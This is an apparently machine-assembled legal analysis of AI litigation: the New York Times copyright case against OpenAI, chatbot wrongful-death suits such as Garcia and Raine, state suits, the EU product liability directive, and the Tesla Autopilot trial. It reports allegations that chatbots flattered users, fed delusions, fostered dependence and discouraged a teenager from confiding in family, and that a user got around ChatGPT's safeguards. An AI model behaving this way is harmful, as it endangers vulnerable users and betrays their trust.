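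Some evidence about the marginal benefit may already exist. According to research by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center, cited by PPC Land, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Newer models have been much more capable than those of 2023, which suggests that a developer can do without fresh articles from many publishers. The evidence is inconclusive because blocking a crawler doesn't remove earlier copies, and OpenAI has bought access to other publishers' work. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the disputed articles and one without, and compare them.

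OpenAI could reply that the same test would be unfair if each owner applied it in turn. Removing one newspaper may make no visible difference, but removing every newspaper, book and website would leave no model. This is a good reason for a court to consider what happens if all owners win. Even then, developers could train a model on text they have licensed or may use freely, though the two sides disagree about how good it would be.

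### The benefits the government claims

On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice entered the case by filing its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). This appears to be the government's first intervention in the copyright cases over AI training, and the filing is advisory, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) explains. The department asked Stein to hold that training on copyrighted text is generally fair use, claiming several kinds of public benefit.

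| Claimed benefit | Support in the filing | Does it depend on unlicensed copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | Announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic | Not shown; it comes from AI in general |
| Creativity | Press reports and one writer's essay | Not shown; licensed models could also help writers |
| Competition among AI developers | No source | Yes, if licences are too expensive for smaller firms |
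| National security | A 2022 web page by a government auditor and two executive orders | Only if licensing would slow American developers |

As examples of benefits to science, the department cited OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Anthropic's account of Claude's work in protein design and analytical chemistry. These are real achievements, and they show that language models produce benefits outside the companies that sell them. But the department did not explain what news articles contributed to a result in geometry. Mathematical papers and textbooks seem more likely to have mattered, and most of their owners are not parties to this case. The benefit to science could still be a reason to worry about a broad ruling against all training, which would also cover those texts.

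The claim about creativity fits copyright law better. In Google v. Oracle the Supreme Court gave weight to benefits connected with new expression, and a model that helps people write, compose or make films provides such benefits. But the department's evidence was thin. It cited a report to show that Times writers use language models to "conceptualize and edit" articles, but the report's headline was about the newspaper's stern warning to freelancers on AI use. Its other example was a writer who had used a language model, together with his background as a physics teacher, to dispute claims about how much water data centres use.

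In one of its examples, the department said that a small publication could compete by generating an image for an article, which "otherwise might require a photographer or license". The example also describes a harm, because the publication saves money by not paying a photographer, who loses the sale. If the photographer's pictures helped train the image generator, this harm is close to what Chhabria meant by dilution.

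The department directly addressed the price of licences only in its argument about competition. It said that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, leaving an oligopoly, and that the fees would mostly go to old media companies with large archives. The benefit to competition does depend on free copying, so this claim is the most relevant to the marginal comparison, but the department cited no figures for it. In a footnote, it took no position on whether a licensing regime would be financially or logistically feasible. It also acknowledged that both large and independent publishers had already made agreements with developers, though it said these covered special access to live, paywalled or proprietary content.

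Licence fees could also vary with a developer's revenue, so that startups would pay little. The filing mentions that the president had encouraged Congress to consider licensing frameworks or collective rights systems, under which one body could license many owners' works. Smaller firms' survival under such a system would depend on its terms and on how large the fees were compared with the cost of computing power, which small developers already struggle to pay.

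On national security, the department relied mainly on a warning by the Government Accountability Office that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. The web page dates from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and gives examples such as drones, robotic ships and advice on missile targets. The department connected this to the case by arguing that rules making AI development harder in the United States would help foreign competitors, some of them in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright. It did not estimate how much licensing would slow developers down. It added that language models can help officials analyse facts of the kind that newspapers report. An agency could get that benefit by licensing the newspapers, without harming them.

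ROSS had made a similar national security argument, though its product had much less to do with national security. The argument is relevant to OpenAI, which makes the kind of general model that the government uses. But the department did not estimate the benefits of the copying or the owners' likely losses.

### Counting outputs on one side only

The department's legal argument depends on separating training from what the model later produces. The department quoted Alsup's view of training approvingly, called Chhabria's passages on dilution mistaken, and argued that training by itself "does not reveal anything to the public at all". On this view, any harm from AI-written books or articles belongs to a later use and cannot count against training.

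The benefits also come from a model's outputs. A judge who excludes the competing works because they are outputs therefore cannot consistently count the scientific results or the help for writers. The Cologne court made a similar distinction when it counted Meta's interest in the finished assistant but set aside the ways people might misuse it.

The department also argued that a work which copies no protected expression cannot cause the kind of harm that copyright law recognises, at whatever stage it appears. This is a better argument, and it does not depend on the separation. As a teenager, the novelist Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him money for each book she later published.

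Those who accept dilution would answer that Didion was one writer who took years to write a book. The news publishers calculated from OpenAI's published prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. The Times has said that it spends nearly $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or around $4,000 each. This difference will persuade a judge who thinks that copyright exists to keep writing worthwhile, but it will be irrelevant to one who thinks that lawful competition never counts as harm.

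Separating downloading from training could also hurt OpenAI. The book authors accuse it and Microsoft of pirating their works and, in the words of the Authors Guild, trading the books with each other "as currency". Alsup condemned Anthropic's library because he judged the downloads separately from the training. In its motion against the authors, OpenAI (2026) argues that its downloading was part of a single transformative use, which is closer to Chhabria's view. The government's filing covered only the training stage, so it did not have to reconcile the two positions.

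The news case involves a milder version of the same problem. The publishers say OpenAI obtained 1.8 million Times articles in a research dataset licensed only for non-commercial use. If Stein follows Alsup on acquisition, the benefits of ChatGPT would not necessarily excuse obtaining the articles this way, because OpenAI could have asked for a commercial licence.

### What the supporting briefs add

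People and groups outside the case gave the judge their views in amicus briefs. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 by the October deadline, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting the defendants and eight neutral. Stein approved 56 on 6 November. The plaintiffs' supporters include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, publishers and screenwriters, while library associations, technology companies and investors back OpenAI.

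On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 favourable filings, including the US government's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, points out that the company left out everything filed for the publishers. The American Council of the Blind joined library and software associations in one of the quoted filings. Groups like these can describe who gains from the technology far more concretely than OpenAI does when it refers to everyone. They still have to show that the gain comes from unlicensed copying and not just from a good language model.

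The most useful dispute in the briefs is about whether developers could buy licences. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. He also calls dilution a speculative collective harm that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address, though he accepts that less direct substitution may count in some circumstances. The Association of American Publishers and its allies reply that licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". The Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA also argue that licences are workable, in a brief joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh.

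Both sides may be right about different texts. AI companies can negotiate with a few hundred large publishers, but not with the owners of billions of web pages. OpenAI has made agreements with more than 20 publications, and the Times licenses its work to another AI company. A judge could therefore find that the public benefit depends on free copying of scattered web text but not of a newspaper archive with one owner and a licensing department. The four fair use factors allow that distinction, but neither side has much reason to propose it.

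The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief for neither side. It considers training probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's fetching of pages to reproduce in its answers. Under its proposal, chatbots that fetch pages would have to follow the pages' licences (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). For Wikipedia, whose text is free to reuse, that mainly means giving credit. The foundation warned that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web (Bonk, 2026, *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*).

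This position follows the marginal comparison closely. Users would get the same answers if ChatGPT credited its sources properly, so the benefit does not depend on ignoring the licence. OpenAI says Browse already gives links and extracts only facts. So the dispute is partly about what ChatGPT's answers contain, which is easier to test than predictions about the future of science.

Estimates of AI's benefits also tend to leave out the harm to sources such as Wikipedia. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) argues that counting only the gains ignores what society loses when its sources of information weaken. If fewer people visit Wikipedia, fewer may become editors, and later models will have poorer text to learn from. This harm is spread as widely as the benefits OpenAI claims, so a court that counts those benefits should count the harm too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which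 is well placed to judge this risk, still concluded that training itself was likely fair.

### The publishers' evidence of harm

The publishers first dispute that the two California rulings are relevant. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports the Times' argument that the authors in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books. The Times also wants Stein to rely on the Supreme Court and on the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind him. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, dismissed the national security argument as industry lobbying "masquerading as national security policy".

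To win on harm, the publishers have to answer OpenAI's data. In 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's expert found 24 that repeated a passage from their articles word for word, or 1,200 per billion. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. They had more success when they deliberately tried to extract articles, using over 250 million prompts and special access to the models, but they still recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of each of those.

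These results make it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT to read Times articles it has memorized. The publishers have a more plausible claim that people no longer visit a news site once a chatbot has answered their question. According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), they quote Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots have the advantage of being "actually designed to answer your question". They also cite figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, that in June 2025 Google collected 18 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI collected 1,500.

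The ratio shows that OpenAI sends publishers few readers relative to what it takes from them, but not that they had more readers before. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. OpenAI says the publishers have criticised his analysis without producing one of their own. The Times has gained revenue and subscribers since ChatGPT's launch, but it might have grown faster without ChatGPT, so Goldfarb's analysis is better evidence. Microsoft's internal records show fewer clicks from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, which may help the publishers, but the figures are blacked out in the public filings.

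Much of this traffic loss might not count as harm under copyright law. When the Second Circuit approved Google's book search in 2015, it accepted that some readers would find a fact in a snippet and not buy the book, but held that copyright does not protect facts. If that reasoning covers ChatGPT's summaries, the publishers' argument would fail even if they had perfect data on lost traffic.

They have therefore turned to dilution, which Chhabria thought might affect news more than other kinds of writing. Besides the $6,800 calculation, they point to Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. This shows that someone can flood the market cheaply, but not that readers or advertisers have left the Denver Post as a result, which was the kind of evidence missing in Kadrey.

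In October 2026, Stein struck from the book authors' evidence a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers funded the study without disclosing it. Albanese reports that the study's author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's motion. The ruling does not show whether the finding was right, but it leaves the authors with less evidence against OpenAI's claim that its models have not hurt book sales.

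The burden of proof may matter more here than it did in California. The publishers stress that OpenAI must prove the absence of harm to existing and potential markets. The Second Circuit applied this burden strictly in 2024, when it ruled against the Internet Archive, a non-profit that had lent out scanned books for free. The court inferred harm although the publishers in that case had produced no sales data, and held that the damage to authors' incentives outweighed the benefit of free access. But the Internet Archive was giving people complete books. An article that ChatGPT writes from facts is a less obvious substitute for the original, and OpenAI has offered more evidence on harm than the Archive did.

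The news organisations opposed OpenAI's motion on 23 October, arguing that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Final replies were due on 6 November. Stein had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, and no date for oral argument had been announced. If he finds that the facts about harm are in real dispute, at least part of the case could go to trial in 2027.

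## Chatbots and the deaths of users: design-defect claims

OpenAI also faces dozens of suits by people who say that ChatGPT harmed them or contributed to a relative's death. The families mainly claim that the company could have built a safer chatbot and chose not to.

Several conditions must hold before a judge can weigh a chatbot's usefulness against a user's death. The chatbot must count as a product, or the company must have owed the user a duty of care. The family's claim must not be barred because the chatbot's words are protected speech, or by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims over what third parties post. The court must also use a defect test that considers a product's benefits, which the consumer-expectations test does not. Nearly all the rulings so far deal with these conditions.

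### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The companies she sued asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before hearing evidence, so Conway had to assume that the facts alleged in Garcia's complaint were true.

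Character Technologies, founded by two former Google engineers, runs Character A.I., an app whose users chat with characters, many of them imitations of fictional people. The characters stutter, show dots as if they were typing, and often insist that they are real. Sewell began using the app in April 2023. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and that some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left the school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and died by suicide shortly after a character asked him to come home to her.

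Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, to which product liability does not apply. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. In an earlier case, a judge rejected a product liability claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing. Conway relied instead on a Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver into hitting someone. That claim concerned a defect in the app itself rather than the ideas it conveyed. Conway held that Character A.I. was likewise a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app. Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks, the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

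Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) describes a finding that the app is a product where the defect arises from its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. An age check is clearly part of the design, but human mannerisms are harder to classify, since a stutter consists of words on a screen. Flattery is harder still, because a less flattering chatbot differs from a flattering one only in what it writes.

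### The free-speech defence

The interests of other users came into Garcia mainly through the company's free-speech defence. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive what its characters write. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. If this defence had succeeded, the company could have defeated Garcia's claim by relying on the interest of millions of users, without having to show that anyone had benefited from the app.

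Garcia's lawyers answered that only people have free-speech rights, and cited an old case about a supposedly talking cat. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company replied that the cat case had nothing to do with the rights of listeners. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy it. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the company had compared its app to protected media without explaining why a language model's words express anything.

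The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that a model's output reflects the expressive choices developers make when they train it, and that Judge Conway overlooked this. A company that adopts this argument will find it harder to claim immunity under Section 230, which covers content that someone else created.

Conway allowed the claims of defective design, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices to continue, including against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology for the app. She reasoned that the company had created a foreseeable risk and could control it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that such early wins may prove false hope for plaintiffs, but also that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That would be a large loss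 to the public, but it is likely only if juries punish designs that no reasonable safeguard could fix. Otherwise, a company can avoid liability by adding the safeguard.

In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026). They settled before anyone had tested Garcia's allegations or a jury had considered whether the app's benefits mattered. A trial might not have reached the question of benefits either, because Florida's Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that a plaintiff can prove a design defect under the consumer-expectations test, without proposing a safer alternative.

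### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases joined with it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco state court that August. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about suicide. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages, that the chatbot kept the conversations going anyway, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family.

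In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The company had acknowledged earlier that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission helps the family show that the danger was foreseeable, but they must still prove that the chatbot's design was a substantial factor in his death.

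In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, so that one court could manage them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the request for coordination, which described five wrongful-death claims over users aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One recently added case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI had added parental controls the autumn before he died, so the case will partly test whether its newer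 safeguards were adequate.

The coordinated cases have not reached trial, and the main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings. If ChatGPT is a product, California's Barker rule can shift the burden of justifying its design to OpenAI. Families could also point to every safeguard that OpenAI has added since a death, because California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that plaintiffs in strict-liability cases may use a maker's later safety improvements as evidence against it.

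If ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence. A California judge handling similar suits against social media companies dismissed the product-liability claims in October 2023 but kept a negligence claim, as the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) explains. Other judges, however, have treated individual features of a platform as products. In a negligence claim, the families would have the burden of proof throughout, so missing evidence about the chatbot's benefits would weaken their case instead of OpenAI's.

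A federal judge let a separate suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar state case, but he decided only that the state case might not resolve everything (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is also suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked for dismissal, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

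### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The state wants civil penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In July it was still arguing that the case belonged in state court and called OpenAI's contrary arguments "frivolous", according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

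On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, expected nine state courts, including Florida's, to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The eight newer suits are at their opening stage. They followed a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety on its social networks, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

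The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They give examples of ChatGPT helping with violence, failing to discourage suicide, feeding delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also argue that OpenAI meant the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion to make users dependent on it. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

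A product's benefits are mostly irrelevant to a deception claim. A company that misleads parents about safety cannot excuse itself by showing that the product has helped other people. OpenAI could still use its wider record to defend the truth of what it said, for example by showing that serious harm is rare among its users. In states that follow the FTC's test, however, courts must weigh benefits when deciding whether a practice is unfair.

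*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026. It also said no system can be perfect and called for industry-wide policies. Having better protections than competitors is relevant to whether a company was careful, but it does not answer a risk-utility claim if the whole industry has left out a worthwhile safeguard. The release of ChatGPT for Teens also suggests that such protections were feasible, at least by August 2026.

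### Which safer design?

Under the risk-utility test, the parties have to argue about particular safeguards. The complaints propose several.

| Proposed design | Evidence that it is feasible | Usefulness it might cost |
|---|---|---|
| End or redirect conversations about suicide | OpenAI's software already flags such messages | Some people in crisis lose a conversation that was helping them |
| Check ages and restrict minors | Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 | Teenagers lose access, and adults may have to prove their age |
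| Less flattery and imitation of emotion | OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update within days in April 2025 | Some users find the chatbot less warm |
| Alert a person or the emergency services | Companies can have staff review flagged messages | Less privacy, false alarms, and perhaps less honesty from users |

An age limit is the easiest safeguard to define, but it would not have helped the users aged 23, 26 and 48. A court would have to ask whether each safeguard would have prevented the death in question.

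If a chatbot ended conversations whenever it detected a risk of suicide, it would also cut off some users who were not at risk, and their number can be estimated. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Consider a hypothetical detector that recognises 90 percent of such users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, such as novelists, nurses and students.

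The 10,000 would lose little, because most could rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The harm to the 1,350 is more serious, because a chatbot that stops replying may leave someone alone at the worst moment. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to use it if a user might be about to harm themselves or others. Families would therefore do better to propose a chatbot that refuses to discuss methods, keeps urging the person to contact someone, and brings in a human when the danger looks serious. This design would cost more to run, but the company could not easily object that it abandons the user.

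How much users lose when a chatbot stops flattering them is partly a matter of taste. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users missed its warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers. A jury could find that the model's value to these users was real but small next to a death, or could agree with the states that their attachment to it was itself the harm.

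It will also be difficult to prove that a different design would have behaved better. A car's designers can point to the part that failed, but nobody programmed a chatbot to write a particular sentence, so the National Law Review suggests that the usual analysis of alternative designs may not fit. Experts could replay the conversation logs through a safer model many times and count how often it responds badly. This would show how the safer model behaves, but not how the user would have replied or whether he would have lived. Under the Barker rule, that uncertainty hurts the family's case less once they have shown that the original design was a cause of the death.

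### Whether help to other users counts

The companies' best argument from wider benefit is that chatbots also save lives. They are cheap and available at any hour, including to people who have no therapist or would not talk to one. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3 percent said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Even a much smaller share of the hundreds of millions of chatbot users would far outnumber the deaths in these lawsuits. However, the students had chosen to use Replika, and the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of them would have recovered anyway.

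OpenAI has argued in court mainly that ChatGPT is a service, that users misused it and that it could not foresee what they would do. If it also argued from ChatGPT's wider benefit, California law would offer some support. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the state's Supreme Court exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design because the public has an interest in the development and availability of affordable medicines, and it did not require each drug maker to prove that interest. An AI company could ask for the same exemption. But a prescription drug reaches a patient only after a regulator has approved it and a doctor has chosen it, and chatbots go through neither check. Drug makers can also still be liable for negligence.

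Families reply that their claim concerns only the missing safeguard. A carmaker cannot excuse a faulty brake by pointing to the people its cars have taken to hospital. The factors in *Barker* largely support the families. They include the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and the adverse consequences of that design for the product and the consumer. Help with homework or small businesses is therefore not weighed, since a chatbot that handled suicide more carefully would provide it just as well.

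Under this reply, some help to other users still counts, though. If a safeguard would drive away lonely people whom the chatbot was helping, the help they lose results from the safer design and belongs in the comparison. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot prevents 100 suicides a year and contributes to 10.

| Per year | No safeguard | Careful safeguard | Blunt safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 100 | 97 | 90 |
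| Deaths contributed to | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Net lives saved | 90 | 95 | 88 |

In every column, the chatbot prevents many more deaths than it causes, so a total comparison would always favour the company. Under a marginal comparison, a family would win if it proposed the careful safeguard and lose if it proposed the blunt one. The parties need figures like these and do not have them. OpenAI is in the best position to collect them, because it has the conversations and can test different safeguards on different groups of users. Makers of driver-assistance systems defend themselves with crash statistics, which others can at least check against police and insurance records.

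A family can also try to keep a chatbot's benefits out of the case by invoking the consumer-expectations test, which California allows where ordinary experience is enough to judge a product. Its lawyer could argue that any parent knows, without an expert, that a chatbot should not encourage a child to die. OpenAI would answer that the safety of a language model is a technical matter that calls for the risk-benefit test.

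No court or jury appears to have decided these questions by early December 2026. The rulings have dealt with whether chatbot claims can go forward, and the only well-known case to get past that stage in 2025, Garcia, ended in a settlement.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European courts will reach the question of defect more quickly. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. ChatGPT was on the market before that date, but a major change to existing software can count as a new product. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so OpenAI could not avoid liability by calling ChatGPT a service. A recital says that information as such is not a product, which leaves some room for an argument like the one in Garcia about ideas and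 design. Companies are liable for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group the product is meant for, and the effect of the product's ability to learn after release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. This makes it harder for a company to rely on terms of use that a teenager ignored, although a court can reduce damages if the injured person was at fault.

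The directive does not list a product's usefulness among the circumstances for judging whether it is defective, and courts applying the 1985 rules disagreed about whether to consider it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a 2009 case about car airbags, considered the cost and benefit of safer designs. In a 2001 case about infected blood transfusions, an English judge refused to consider either the benefit of blood to society or the fact that nobody could have avoided the infection. English judges later accepted, in cases about artificial hips, that risks and benefits could be compared. National courts may therefore differ over chatbots until the EU Court of Justice decides the question.

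The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Claimants could try to use this second presumption when a chatbot breaches the AI Act's ban on systems that cause significant harm by exploiting a person's age.

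The most important presumption for chatbots covers technically complex products. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the case after disclosure, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the company disproves it. A recital gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, along with claims that would otherwise require the injured person to explain how an AI system works internally. A family in Lyon could therefore rely on the presumption if its expert could not explain why ChatGPT wrote a sentence, whereas a family in San Francisco might lose on that point.

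A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defect must have been undiscoverable for the whole period in which the maker controls the product, not only on the day of its release. OpenAI can update ChatGPT at any time, so the defence would fail if nobody could have discovered a risk in 2023 but researchers found it before a death in 2027. The defence depends on whether the risk was discoverable, not on whether anyone knew how to remove it. In most American states, a maker that proves there was no feasible safer design will usually win. In Europe, a company that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations and has no solution cannot use this defence, though it may still argue that the public was not entitled to expect more safety.

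The directive is more generous to companies about later improvements. A product is not defective merely because a better one has since come onto the market, so OpenAI could release a safer model in Europe without conceding that the old one was defective. Member states may exclude the defence that a risk was undiscoverable, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules.

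## Driver assistance and driverless cars: average safety against one death

Nobody knows how many suicides chatbots have prevented, so the parties in those cases argue about benefits without figures. Road safety is easier to measure because police and insurers record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Researchers can use these figures to compare the crash rates of different kinds of car. Carmakers can offer evidence of a benefit spread across many people, and courts and regulators have had to decide how much that evidence matters after a particular person has died.

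A driver-assistance system steers the car and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. A driverless car, such as a Waymo taxi, has nobody at the wheel. The most important verdict so far concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn him about them or brake. It ran through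 the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted that he had not been looking and settled with the victims separately. Angulo and Benavides's family also sued Tesla, alleging three design defects and a failure to warn. Tesla (2025) answered each design claim in a motion after the trial.

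| Alleged defect | Proposed design | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | Geofencing, which blocks it on those roads | Only one of more than 70 models with driver assistance had this in 2019 |
| The car checked only for hands on the wheel | A camera that watches the driver | Only four cars had one, and McGee's hands were on the wheel |
| Automatic braking reacted only to vehicles ahead in the same lane | Warnings or braking for other obstacles | No car in 2019 could have stopped, and wider braking would cause false alarms |

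The plaintiffs had good evidence on the first two points. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock a driver out of Autopilot for ignoring warnings. According to Law360, a crash-reconstruction expert told jurors that McGee would stop the car to reset Autopilot rather than drive without it.

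Tesla's best argument was that McGee might have crashed in any car, because he was pressing the accelerator and looking at the floor. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could have been distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

### What the jury heard about average safety

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed that Autopilot would have saved about half a million people if every car had it. Tesla also published a Vehicle Safety Report that purported to show its cars were far safer with Autopilot on than off.

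Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that Musk's public statements and Tesla's promotional videos were admissible, even though McGee did not claim to have relied on Musk. She reasoned in her *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* that this evidence would help jurors decide what an ordinary consumer expected Autopilot to do. Florida uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test. Under the first, a maker's safety claims can weaken its defense because they raise the level of safety buyers expect.

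That ruling did not mention fleet-wide crash figures, and no published ruling appears to have limited what they could be used to prove. The jury did hear about them, at least from the plaintiffs' side. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) printed transcript excerpts, supplied by an unnamed source, from the testimony of Mendel Singer, a statistician at Case Western Reserve University. Singer told jurors that Tesla counted its own crashes only when a safety device such as an airbag had deployed, but counted other cars' crashes from police reports. He added that the comparison group included buses and lorries, that Tesla had corrected four years of wrong data without explaining the error, and that no independent researcher had checked the raw numbers. The jury also heard a Tesla engineer say that before March 2018 the company had kept no record of crashes per mile with Autopilot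 on.

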